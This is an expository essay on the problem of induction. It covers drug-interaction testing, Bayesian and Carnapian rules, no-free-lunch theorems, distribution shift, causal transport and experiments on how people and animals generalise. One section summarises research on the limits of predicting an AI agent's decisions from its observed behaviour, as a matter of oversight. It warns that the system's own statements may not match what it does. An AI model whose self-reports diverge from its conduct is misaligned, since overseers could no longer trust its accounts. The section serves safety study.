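One response to such cases is to test every combination before anyone uses it. Twenty drugs give 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6), and the numbers rise steeply from there.

| Drugs | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 190 | 1,140 |
| **100** | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| **1,000** | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Testing every pair and triple of twenty drugs, with six volunteers for each combination, would require 7,980 volunteer places. If each drug came in two doses, there would be four versions of every pair and eight of every triple. Wiśniowska and colleagues call the number of combinations that might lengthen the QT interval "practically infinite". They searched the literature up to 2014 and found published trials of 96 such combinations.

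Patients take drug combinations that nobody has tested. Wiśniowska and colleagues cite a study of 1.1 million Americans who had been prescribed drugs that can lengthen the QT interval. Over 9 per cent were taking two such drugs at once, and 0.7 per cent, or nearly 8,000 people, were taking three or more.

Testing every pair of substances would not settle what three of them do together. For example, one drug might harm the heart at high levels, and the body might clear it with either of two enzymes. If a second drug blocks one enzyme and a third blocks the other, any two of the three drugs are safe together, because either one enzyme still works or the harmful drug is absent. In a patient who takes all three, both enzymes are blocked, so the first drug can build up to levels that harm the heart.

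Small trials also miss rare harms. If a combination causes a dangerous arrhythmia in one person in a thousand, the chance that none of six volunteers will have one is over 99 per cent. Instead of waiting for an arrhythmia, Honig and his colleagues measured the QT interval, which lengthened in everyone. They knew to measure it only because of earlier cases.

Pharmacologists therefore test mechanisms as well as combinations. Suppose that five enzymes clear most drugs. A laboratory can test which of the five clear each drug and which of them the drug inhibits. That makes ten tests per drug, or 10,000 for a thousand drugs, compared with half a million trials for the pairs alone, and the same results apply to triples. Someone could have used such a table of results to predict that ketoconazole would raise the level of terfenadine in the blood, but not that this was dangerous, because drug companies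 did not then routinely test hay-fever remedies for their effect on the QT interval.

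## Mathematical results on what past observations determine

Pharmacologists who use a table of enzymes to predict the effects of an untried drug combination assume that each enzyme works the same way in every mixture. Mathematicians can state such assumptions precisely and prove what follows from them and a given set of observations. The proofs show how much we have to assume before we can infer anything about a new case from past ones. They do not refute Hume, because the assumptions go beyond anything observed.

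### Laplace's rule of succession

Hume found no reasoning that leads from the observation that a hundred loaves were nourishing to the conclusion that the next one will be, but one might still hope to show that it probably will. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, found a way to calculate such probabilities in an essay that appeared in 1764, after his death, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the method. Henderson thinks Bayes may have written the essay in direct response to Hume's *Enquiry*.

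Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, noting the colour of each and putting it back. If she knew that 60 per cent of the balls were white, she could calculate the chance of drawing two white balls in a row (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Bayes and Laplace wanted to go in the other direction, from the draws to the contents of the urn. They began by treating every proportion of white balls, from none to all, as equally probable, and used each draw to adjust those probabilities. If w of the first N balls are white, the probability that the next is white is then

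> (w + 1) / (N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Before any draw, it gives white a probability of 1/2. Drawing one white ball raises that to 2/3, because a white draw is more likely from an urn with many white balls. If someone has eaten 100 loaves and all were nourishing, the probability that the next will be is 101/102, or just over 99 per cent.

Under the same assumptions, long runs of nourishing loaves are much less probable. The probability that the next m loaves will all nourish is 101/(101 + m), which is about a half for the next 100 loaves and 1 per cent for the next 10,000. This probability approaches zero as m grows, so, as Costa (2025) points out in *From Hume to Jaynes*, the law "all loaves nourish, forever" has probability zero, however many nourishing loaves anyone has eaten.

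The statistician Harold Jeffreys tried to repair this in 1939 by reserving half of the initial probability for the law. A hundred good loaves then raise the law's probability to 101/102. But as Costa objects, the data cannot determine how much to reserve. If we reserve one part in a million, a hundred good loaves raise the law's probability only to about 1 in 10,000.

The probability that the next loaf will be good also depends on which rule is used to calculate it. Carnap described a family of rules which, for two possible outcomes, have the form (w + k)/(N + 2k), where w is the number of good loaves among the N observed and k can be any positive number. Laplace's rule has k = 1. If all of the first hundred loaves were good, the probability for the next one is only 2/3 with k = 100, and barely above a half with k = 10,000. Someone who uses a very large k hardly learns from experience, and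 no run of loaves can prove her choice of k wrong.

We need a reason to treat loaves as if they were drawn from an urn. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified the assumption that justifies this, which he called exchangeability. It means that the order of the cases carries no information, so "good, good, bad" is as probable as "bad, good, good". He proved that anyone who assumes this about an endless series must make the same predictions as someone drawing from an urn of unknown composition.

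A changed condition can break this assumption. Suppose a baker makes the first hundred loaves from dry rye and the next one from rye that has stood in a damp barn, where a poisonous fungus may have grown. She won't think "a hundred good loaves, then a bad one" is as probable as "a bad loaf, then a hundred good ones", because she knows which loaf contains the damp rye, so the figure of 101/102 doesn't apply to that loaf.

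The carpenter might assume exchangeability separately for joints loaded in the warm and joints loaded in a frost. If she applies Laplace's rule to each group, her first frosty joint has w = 0 and N = 0, so the rule gives 1/2, where Reichenbach's gave the undefined 0/0. But Laplace's rule gives 1/2 for anything nobody has ever tried. She could let the warm joints influence her prediction for the frosty one, but she would have to decide by how much.

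Donald Williams and, later, David Stove tried to avoid starting probabilities. They argued that, as a matter of arithmetic, most large samples resemble the populations they come from. For example, whatever fraction of a million joints is sound, more than 99 per cent of the possible samples of a thousand joints contain a fraction of sound joints within five percentage points of the true one. They concluded that the sample we have very probably resembles its population.

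Henderson reports Ian Hacking's objection that "most samples match" means the method usually succeeds, not that this particular sample probably matches. A simpler difficulty is that even the argument's defenders agree nobody should use it if she knows her sampling favours some cases over others. The carpenter knows that she never tests joints in a frost, so the joints she has tested are at best a sample of warm joints.

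### Rival laws that fit the same evidence

Probabilities are also of limited use in choosing between hypotheses that fit all the observations. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) reviews Karl Popper's argument that if two hypotheses both imply the evidence, the evidence can make both more probable but cannot change the ratio of their probabilities.

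Suppose that before any tests the carpenter gives a probability of 30 per cent to "20 kilograms at every temperature" and 10 per cent to "20 kilograms above freezing and nothing below". She divides the remaining 60 per cent among other hypotheses, all of which her tests at 10, 20 and 30 degrees then eliminate. The two surviving hypotheses rise to 75 and 25 per cent, which is still a ratio of three to one. Her 75 per cent confidence that the joint will hold in a frost therefore comes from a preference she had before the tests.

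Popper called this result "shattering". That seems too strong, because the initial ratio doesn't have to be arbitrary. The carpenter could base it on how other glues behave in the cold.

Popper's examples included Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. He thought they fitted the evidence of 1917 equally well, which isn't quite right, because Einstein had already explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Astronomers got stronger evidence in 1919 by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse, since the two theories predict different amounts of bending when starlight passes the Sun. The carpenter could similarly run a test in the frost.

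Popper and David Miller went further in 1983 and argued that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. If the hypothesis is "both of these loaves are good" and the evidence is "the first is good", then on their account the part that goes beyond the evidence is "either both are good or the first is bad". On Laplace's assumptions, the probability of this part is 5/6 before anyone tastes the first loaf and falls to 2/3 when that loaf turns out to be good.

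The arithmetic is correct, but Richard Jeffrey and others rejected the conclusion. One reason to doubt it is that "the second loaf is good" also goes beyond the evidence, yet its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Most people who ask whether we can learn from experience are asking about predictions like this one.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no way of learning from data is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain the theorems with an example about bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

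Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Assume these three features determine whether a bowl is tasty. Suppose you have tried five of the eight kinds. Each of the other three may be tasty or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and all eight are consistent with what you have tasted.

A learner, in this setting, is any rule that goes from the five results to predictions about the other three bowls. Whatever three predictions the learner makes, the eight labellings divide up in the same way:

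| Correct predictions | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| **3** | 1 |
| **2** | 3 |
| **1** | 3 |
| **0** | 1 |

On average over the eight labellings, the learner gets one and a half of the three bowls right, the same as by tossing a coin. This is true whether the learner continues the pattern in the data or always predicts the opposite. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Computer scientists often choose the method that does best on data they have held back, but in his view they would have just as much justification for choosing the one that does worst.

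The obvious objection is that averaging over all eight labellings with equal weight assumes that the tastiness of each bowl is like a separate toss of a fair coin. Under that assumption, the observed bowls give no information about the others, so it is no surprise that nobody can learn to predict them.

Laplace also treated all the possibilities equally, but he applied this to proportions instead of labellings. Suppose all five bowls you tried were tasty. If every labelling is equally probable, the chance that the other three are all tasty is 1/8. If every proportion of tasty bowls is equally probable, as Laplace assumed, the chance is 2/3. So the advice to treat all possibilities equally doesn't determine a probability until someone specifies what the possibilities are.

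Wolpert replied that his critics had no better reason for unequal weights, which could be chosen to favour any learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert needs a reason for his equal weights too, and has not given one. They keep a weaker theorem that doesn't use an average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the oatmeal example, suppose the truth is the opposite of each of the learner's three predictions. The learner gets every bowl wrong, and a rule that makes the opposite predictions gets every bowl right.

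Their main reply is that many standard algorithms need the user to supply a model, meaning a set of candidate rules, as well as data. The algorithm then picks the candidate that best fits the data. Mathematicians can prove that, given enough data, this choice will do nearly as well as the best candidate in the set, which is a good reason to pick the candidate with the fewest errors rather than the most.

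Suppose your model contains only rules on which tastiness depends on at most one feature. You find that a hot, bright bowl with no smell and a hot, dull, smelly one are tasty, while a cold, bright, smelly bowl and a cold, dull one with no smell are not. The only rule in the model that fits is "hot bowls are tasty". These four bowls therefore determine whether each of the other four is tasty, though without the model they would not determine this for any of them.

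If a cold bowl can be tasty when it is bright and has no smell, the model is wrong and so is the prediction for that bowl. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the more general point that an algorithm can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification. Norton would say that we have to justify the model with facts about oatmeal.

### A bound on error after the conditions change

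Learning theorists usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones and in the same proportions. This assumption fails under what engineers call a distribution shift, when people use a system in conditions that differ from those in which they trained or tested it. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on how much such a shift can increase a system's error rate.

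They use the example of a spam filter. A company trains it on messages that a group of old users have marked as spam or not, and then gives it to a new user who receives different mail. For any filter in the class that the company is considering,

> error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + D + λ

D measures how much the two sets of mail differ for filters of this class. Any two filters disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new, and D is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. (Ben-David and colleagues define the "divergence" as twice this amount.) The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new mail that any single filter in the class achieves.

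Let B be that best filter. The company's filter can misclassify a new message only if B misclassifies it or the two filters disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on new mail than on old mail, and on old mail they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. If the company's filter misclassifies 2 per cent of old mail, D is 5 per cent and λ is 3 per cent, it misclassifies at most 10 per cent of new mail.

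The company can measure the error on old mail because the old users marked their messages. It can estimate D without marks from the new user by counting the messages on which filters disagree. (The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the company collects more mail.) But λ includes the best filter's error on the new mail, which nobody can measure without knowing which of the new messages are spam.

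Suppose the new user gets the same mixture of messages as the old users, and half of them are about mortgages. The old users regard those as spam and want the rest. The new user is buying a house and wants only the messages about mortgages. A filter that was perfect for the old users will be wrong about every message she gets. D is zero because the two inboxes look the same, and λ is 100 per cent, which accounts for the whole error. If she had agreed with the old users, λ would have been zero, but her unmarked inbox would have looked the same.

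A lack of overlap between the old and new conditions also raises D. Suppose the carpenter considers all rules of the form "the joint holds above temperature t and fails below it". The rules with t at 10 below zero and at 5 above agree about all her tested joints but disagree about every joint at 5 below. D is therefore 100 per cent, and the theorem allows every prediction about the frost to be wrong, though it doesn't imply that they will be, because it sets only an upper limit on error.

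A few labelled cases from the new conditions can help, such as the first messages that the new user marks. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much weight to give these cases when there are many more old ones. In an experiment on classifying the sentiment of texts, an intermediate weighting did better than using only old cases, using only new cases or giving every case equal weight.

### The transport formula

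Doctors often have to apply the results of a trial to people who differ from those in it. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 80 per cent of young patients and 30 per cent of old ones. If the trial's patients were mostly young, its overall success rate will be too high for a town where most people are old. But someone who knows the ages of the townspeople can correct it:

- In a population that is 80 per cent young, the treatment will succeed in 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent of patients.
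- In a population that is 20 per cent young, it will succeed in 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 per cent.

The general version of this calculation is a transport formula:

> P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z

Here y is success, x is the treatment, z is age, and the asterisk marks the new population. The expression "do(x)" means that doctors give people the treatment, rather than observe those who choose it. The success rate at each age comes from the trial, and the age distribution comes from a census of the new population.

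The calculation is correct only if the populations differ in no relevant respect except age. If many young people in the new town take another drug that interferes with the treatment, it may succeed in fewer than 80 per cent of them. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) investigate which assumptions permit such a calculation. An investigator draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and marks every variable whose causes may work differently in the new population. If she leaves a variable unmarked, she assumes that its causes work the same way in both populations.

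The correct formula can depend on the diagram, even when the figures are the same. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes three cases. In the first, the populations differ in age, and the formula above is correct.

In another, doctors have recorded something that is only correlated with age, such as grey hair. Suppose half the people in each of two towns are old. In the first town, all the old people and none of the young are grey, and the treatment succeeds in 80 per cent of the young and 30 per cent of the old, or 55 per cent overall. In the second town, half of the old people dye their hair, so only a quarter of the population is grey. A doctor who used the transport formula with hair colour in place of age would predict a success rate of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5 per cent there. The right answer is still 55 per cent, because the two towns have the same mix of ages.

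The remaining case involves something that the treatment changes. Suppose a drug succeeds in 90 per cent of the patients whose blood pressure it lowers and 40 per cent of the others. If it lowers blood pressure in 80 per cent of one population and 50 per cent of another, it succeeds in 80 per cent of the first and 65 per cent of the second. To predict the success rate in the second population, a doctor has to know how blood pressure responds to the drug there, which a census does not record.

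Pearl and Bareinboim give a procedure for deciding whether a diagram permits any such formula, and Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that the underlying test succeeds whenever such a formula exists. If the test fails, the investigator needs either more assumptions or data from the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that assumptions are "self-destructive in their honesty", because spelling one out invites criticism of it. Researchers therefore usually prefer to list threats to their conclusions.

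The transport formula can predict what will happen in a new mixture of conditions only if each condition has already been tried. If nobody over eighty took part in the trial, the formula lacks a success rate for that age group. The carpenter could likewise use her tests to predict how many joints will fail in a workshop that is at 30 degrees more often than hers, but not in one that is below freezing.

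### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Pearl and Bareinboim call a question identifiable, given certain assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same data also give the same answer. The carpenter's question about the frost is not identifiable from her notebook. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask a similar question about AI systems. If an observer has watched a system make decisions and seen the results, how much can she infer about its decisions in conditions where she has not watched it?

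The three Google DeepMind researchers assume that the system behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the best expected result according to that model. They make no claim about what happens inside the system. They also assume that it is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the setting where the observer watches it. In the basic version, the observer knows the system's goal and has unlimited data about each decision. These assumptions make the observer's task easier than it would be in practice.

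In the main example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The patients are of five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart, and each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Level 1 | Fails | Works |
| **2** | Level 0 | Fails | Works |
| **3** | Level 0 | Works | Fails |
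| **4** | Level 1 | Works | Works |
| **5** | Level 0 | Fails | Fails |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the system prefers treatment 1. Now suppose that doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were at level 1 already. But nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 at that level, so the system could expect anything of them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that it might have:

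| Patient type, now at level 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| **2** | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| **3** | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| **4** | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| **5** | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| **Success rate** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

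Both models fit everything the observer has seen. Under model A, the system will give the new patients treatment 1, and under model B it will give them treatment 0. More data from the original patients would not help her tell the models apart, because the models match exactly on those patients.

Sometimes the observer can rule out decisions in a new condition because each would be worse than some alternative in every model that fits her data. Bellot and colleagues call the system weakly predictable in that condition if she can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. The two are equivalent when there are only two treatments. With ten, weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision she can rule out is the dangerous one.

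Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when somebody fixes a variable at a known value, as the second drug does. The best and worst results that each treatment could have at level 1 show how it works. Of the original patients, 40 per cent were at level 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of these, so its success rate with the new patients must be at least 40 per cent, and could reach 100 per cent if it also works for everyone else. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients, so its success rate must be between 20 and 80 per cent.

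The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the worst possible result of treatment 1 is better than the best possible result of treatment 0. In symbols, the condition is

> S₁ − (S₀ + 1 − p) > 0

where p is the share of the original patients who were at level 1, and S₁ and S₀ are the shares who were at level 1 and for whom treatments 1 and 0 worked. Here this comes to 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so she cannot rule out treatment 0. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so she cannot rule out treatment 1 either. The full theorem also covers predictions about a particular group of patients, with a correction for how many people might belong to that group after the change.

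The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance was already common. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients had been at level 1, and treatment 1 had worked for 80 per cent of these and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. The condition would then give 0.72 − (0.18 + 0.1) = 0.44, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. If no original patient had been at level 1, the result would be −1 whatever else she had seen, and she would know nothing about the system's choice.

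Theorem 1 holds in both directions, so whenever no decision meets its condition, there are two models that fit all the data and lead to opposite choices. No analysis of the same behaviour can then decide between them without further assumptions.

### What further information and assumptions buy

Watching the system in more settings can improve the prediction. Theorem 2 covers a system grounded in several settings, including some where experimenters have already fixed part of what will be fixed in the new one. If the new patients will have both their blood pressure and their diet fixed, data from a hospital that fixes only blood pressure can narrow the range, because some patients there will happen to have the same diet.

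Theorem 3 concerns a system that learns that something about its patients has changed, but not how. The observer then cannot rule anything out, however much behaviour she has recorded. Under Theorem 4, she can do somewhat better if she and the system know how common each kind of patient is in the new population. Bellot and colleagues give the example of moving the medical system to older patients, 90 per cent of whom are at level 1. Even knowing this, the observer cannot rule out a treatment in their example.

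They also relax the assumptions about the system. Its model may be only roughly right, or its goal may be closely related to the patient's recovery but not the same. The table gives the smallest possible lead of each treatment over the other at level 1, by the system's own estimate. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's smallest possible lead is above zero.

| What the observer can assume | Smallest lead of treatment 1 | Smallest lead of treatment 0 |
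|---|---|---|
| **Everyone is at level 1 and the system's model is right about the original patients** | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| **The same, but the model may be slightly wrong** | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| **The same as the first row, but whenever a patient recovers, the system's own goal is met at least 90% of the time** | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| **90% are at level 1, for unknown reasons** | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| **Something about blood pressure has changed** | −1.00 | −1.00 |

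Knowledge of causes can help much more. Suppose the observer and the system both know that blood pressure is unrelated to anything else that affects recovery, as if it were assigned by lottery. The original patients at level 1 are then representative of everyone. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the system must expect treatment 1 to do better, and the observer can predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which blood pressure is unrelated to other causes of recovery only among patients who are alike in some further respect. This narrows the range but doesn't always determine which treatment the system will choose.

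Theorems 5 and 6 are about the system's beliefs rather than its future behaviour. On one definition, a decision is fair to a man if he would have had the same expected result as a woman. If a treatment works for 60 per cent of men, the system might believe that those men, had they been women, would have done anywhere from 60 points worse to 40 points better. That range always includes zero but also extends far from it, so no one can ever tell from the system's behaviour that it considers a decision unfair, or even that it considers the decision nearly fair.

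Behaviour is more informative about harm. Treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of the original patients and treatment 1 fails for 40 per cent. The patients whom treatment 1 harms, in the sense that treatment 0 would have cured them, are the overlap between these groups. An observer who looks only at success rates can conclude that the system puts this overlap somewhere between none and 40 per cent. (In the first table it is 20 per cent, namely type 3, but no patient receives both treatments, so she cannot see this.)

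These theorems count every model that fits the data, however far-fetched, so one might object that they are too pessimistic. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that working without probabilities may be a limitation. If the observer thought model A nine times as probable as model B, she could predict treatment 1 with some confidence. But the two models fit her data equally well, so by Popper's argument the nine-to-one ratio must come from something other than those data, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system or of how similar systems have behaved.

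The theorems may be too optimistic in other respects. They assume that the system's choices are consistent enough to come from a single model, and they do not cover feedback, where a decision changes a patient's condition and the new condition changes the next decision. They also do not use anything the system says about itself. The observer could ask it which treatment it would give to patients on the second drug, but Bellot and colleagues warn that its answers may not match its behaviour.

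## Experiments on how people and animals generalise from likeness

The theorems show that nobody can predict a new case from past ones without some further assumption. People and animals constantly make such predictions, so they must favour some over others, and psychologists can find out which. Hume thought that custom leads us to expect like effects from things that look alike, and that repetition strengthens the expectation. Experiments suggest that he was partly right about both, but that people and animals are more selective than he supposed about which likenesses they rely on.

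### One example or twenty

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) quoted Hume on eggs and Mill's question about single instances in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, then put a version of the problem to 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan. Each student imagined exploring a little-known Pacific island and meeting, for example, a blue bird called a shreeble, then guessed what percentage of the island's shreebles were blue. Other questions concerned a tribe called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. Some students read that they had met one example of each thing, and others three or twenty, all with the property in question.

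The table gives the average guess for each property across all three sample sizes. It also shows how many students explained their guess by saying that such things are alike in this respect, and how many by saying that they vary.

| Property | Average guess | "They are alike" | "They vary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Floridium burns with a green flame** | 94% | 31 | 6 |
| **Floridium conducts electricity** | 94% | 31 | 8 |
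| **Barratos men are brown** | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| **Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees** | 84% | 8 | 19 |
| **Shreebles are blue** | 81% | 6 | 22 |
| **Barratos men are obese** | 58% | 5 | 31 |

For the top three properties, the most common guess was 100 per cent even among students given only one example. These students generalised more readily from that one example than other students did from twenty blue shreebles or twenty obese tribesmen. Whether people generalise from a single member of a tribe therefore depends on the property. A larger sample clearly raised the guesses about obesity. It may also have raised those about blue shreebles, but that difference could be due to chance.

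Repetition therefore mattered most where the students expected variation, which is also where a statistician would want a larger sample. Hume could fairly reply that the students had formed habits about metals and peoples long before they heard of floridium, and applied those habits to the one example. But then such a prediction depends mostly on beliefs about which things vary in which respects.

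Such beliefs can be false. Nisbett and colleagues themselves wrote that either all samples of an element conduct electricity or none do, but graphite and diamond are both carbon, and only graphite conducts. An explorer who had tested twenty lumps of graphite would be no better able to predict whether diamond conducts than one who had tested a single lump.

How much people think a group varies also depends on whether they belong to it. George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a man making a simple choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. The students then guessed how a hundred others at his university had chosen. They generalised more from him when they believed he came from the other university. They knew less about its students, and seem to have found it easier to imagine them as alike.

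When Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with 115 Michigan students, the difference between the universities was about the same size, but their sample was smaller and the difference could have been due to chance. They also asked half the students to first list the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in the film. These students generalised more from the man's choice, although they had learned nothing new about him or anyone else.

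### Names, looks and hidden powers

Hume's claim that we go by appearances should fit young children best, since psychologists had long described them as captivated by how things look. Gelman and Markman (1986) tested this in *Categories and induction in young children* with sets of three pictures. In one set, a four-year-old saw a tropical fish and heard that "this fish" stays underwater to breathe, then saw a dolphin and heard that "this dolphin" pops above the water to breathe. The third picture showed a shark that looked much more like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a fish and asked the child how it breathes.

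Nineteen children answered twenty questions of this kind, about animals, plants and substances. They went by the name 68 per cent of the time. Children who had only the third picture to go on picked the same answers 53 per cent of the time, which is about what guessing would produce. When the experimenter gave the third picture the name of the thing it resembled, another group chose the answer that fitted both name and looks 88 per cent of the time. Looks therefore had some influence, but no child consistently went by looks when they conflicted with the name. When the experiment was repeated with eighteen new children, they went by the name 73 per cent of the time. Stanford students who answered harder questions about similar pictures did so 86 per cent of the time.

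The children may only have been matching words. To a four-year-old, a shared name may be one more feature that makes two things seem alike, as a shared colour would be. To test this, Gelman and Markman used different names for the same kind of thing, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and the children still chose by kind 63 per cent of the time. In another version the names matched, but the children only had to decide which colour of dot to put on the third picture. They matched the dots by name 57 per cent of the time, not reliably more than chance. The gap between 63 and 57 per cent is too small to settle whether the children were only matching words, and psychologists still disagree about what names mean to young children.

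Some properties do depend on looks. A little fish weighs less than a shark, though both are fish. When Gelman and Markman asked about weight and similar properties, the children chose by name only 49 per cent of the time. Of the twenty children, four consistently went by looks, four consistently went by name, and twelve had no clear policy. Many four-year-olds seem to have learned that a name is a good guide to a thing's properties, but not which properties it can predict.

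The experimenter had also done the hardest part for the children by telling them which things belonged together. Frank Keil told children about an animal that looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart and raccoon parents. Children under about seven said it was a skunk. A carpenter who buys a second tube of glue is more like the children who heard the names, because she relies on the label and therefore on the manufacturer having put the same thing in both tubes.

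Other experiments gave children direct evidence of an object's causal power. For *Detecting blickets*, Gopnik and Sobel (2000) built a machine that lit up and played music when certain objects were placed on it. Children aged two, three and four saw an object called a "blicket" set off the machine. They then watched as other objects did or did not set it off, and had to say which of them were also blickets. In another task, the experimenter told the children which objects were blickets, and they had to predict which would set off the machine.

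Objects of the same colour and shape could differ in whether they activated the machine. Even the two-year-olds sometimes named an object by its effect on the machine rather than its looks, and sometimes predicted its effect from its name. They seldom called an object a blicket if the machine had lit up in its presence but the object had not caused it. These results fit poorly with the view that the mind expects similar effects from things that look alike.

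But the children also sometimes reported, wrongly, that two objects that looked the same had had the same effect on the machine, which fits Hume's account very well. If people misremember the past as more regular than it was, they will have too much confidence in the regularities they project from it.

### What rats learn from being ill

Hume thought that animals, too, learn by custom. John Garcia found that a rat that meets a taste, a light and a noise just before something unpleasant does not become wary of all three, as it would if custom simply joined whatever occurs together. While studying low doses of radiation, he and his colleagues noticed that rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. The taste of the plastic seemed to put them off.

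Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They made some rats ill with radiation or lithium and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. This rules out the explanations that tastes are just easier to learn about or that illness is just a worse punishment.

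Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some referees objecting that it had too many treatments and others that it had too few. He and his colleagues then tested the size and flavour of food pellets instead. *Cues* (Garcia, McGowan and colleagues, 1968) reported that rats made ill learned to avoid a flavour but not a size, while rats given shocks learned to avoid a size but not a flavour.

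The critics had one good point, which was that neither experiment had a control group (Domjan, 2015, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*). A shock makes a rat briefly warier of any unfamiliar light or noise, and illness makes it warier of any unfamiliar taste, so the rats might have been wary without having learned a connection. In 1981 Domjan and Van Miller addressed this by giving every rat except the controls both a shock and a bout of illness, on successive days. Only one of the two followed the light or the taste. Rats shocked after the light almost stopped drinking from the spout that lit up, and rats made ill after the taste almost stopped drinking sweetened water. Pairing the light with illness or the taste with shock had no detectable effect. The rats learned from a single pairing, although Hume thought a habit needed repetition.

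Adult rats may have learned from experience that stomach trouble usually comes from food, so Domjan's group tested one-day-old rats. The pups' eyes and ears had not opened, so the group used smooth cardboard underfoot instead of light and noise. As before, illness put the pups off the taste and shock put them off the cardboard. Domjan concludes that the bias probably has a strong genetic basis. He also counts fewer than a dozen studies with the complete design, five of them by his own group, so the effect has had less independent checking than one might expect for such a well-known result.

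This bias is useful for a rat in a sewer, because poisons usually have a taste and rarely come with a flash of light. In Miller and Domjan's laboratory, it made some rats miss a connection that the experimenters had arranged. Rats can learn to link a taste with a shock under other conditions, but less easily.

### Continuing a curve

The carpenter's question about the frost is about a quantity, and none of these experiments asked anyone to predict beyond a tested range. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) asked people to do this in *Extrapolation*. They told 108 students at Purdue University that a substance raises people's arousal. On each trial, a bar on a screen showed an amount of the substance, and the student set a second bar to predict the arousal. A third bar then showed the right answer.

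The scale for the substance ran from 0 to 100, but in 200 training trials the students saw only amounts between 30 and 70. Then came 45 new amounts, a third of them below that range and a third above it, without any right answers. For some students the rule was a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30. For others it was a curve that rose and gradually levelled off, or a hill with its top in the middle:

> y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

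In training, the hill looks quite gentle. It rises from 177 to 210 and falls back to 177. Outside the training range it drops steeply, to about 2 at either end of the scale. The students could have dealt with the new amounts in several ways, which give very different answers at 100:

| | Straight line | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 250 | 2 |
| **Repeat the answer learned for the nearest amount, 70** | 184 | 177 |
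| **Continue in a straight line from the slope at 70** | 250 | 77 |

The students' predictions went well beyond the answers they had learned, whereas students who had only memorised pairs of bars would have repeated the nearest answer. On the whole the predictions had roughly the right shape, with some systematic errors. The students differed most from one another on the hill. DeLosh and colleagues compared four mathematical models of what the students were doing. The model that came closest overall stores the training examples and, given a new amount, continues from them in a straight line. Anything that works this way will do well on a straight rule and go wrong where a curve bends outside the training range.

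Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria had earlier found the same tendency. They gave people five years of figures for pollution that was growing exponentially, and the people's forecasts were close to a straight line. If the level has doubled each year, from 100 to 1,600, the next figure should be 3,200. Someone who just adds the last increase again will predict 2,400, and the error will grow every year after that.

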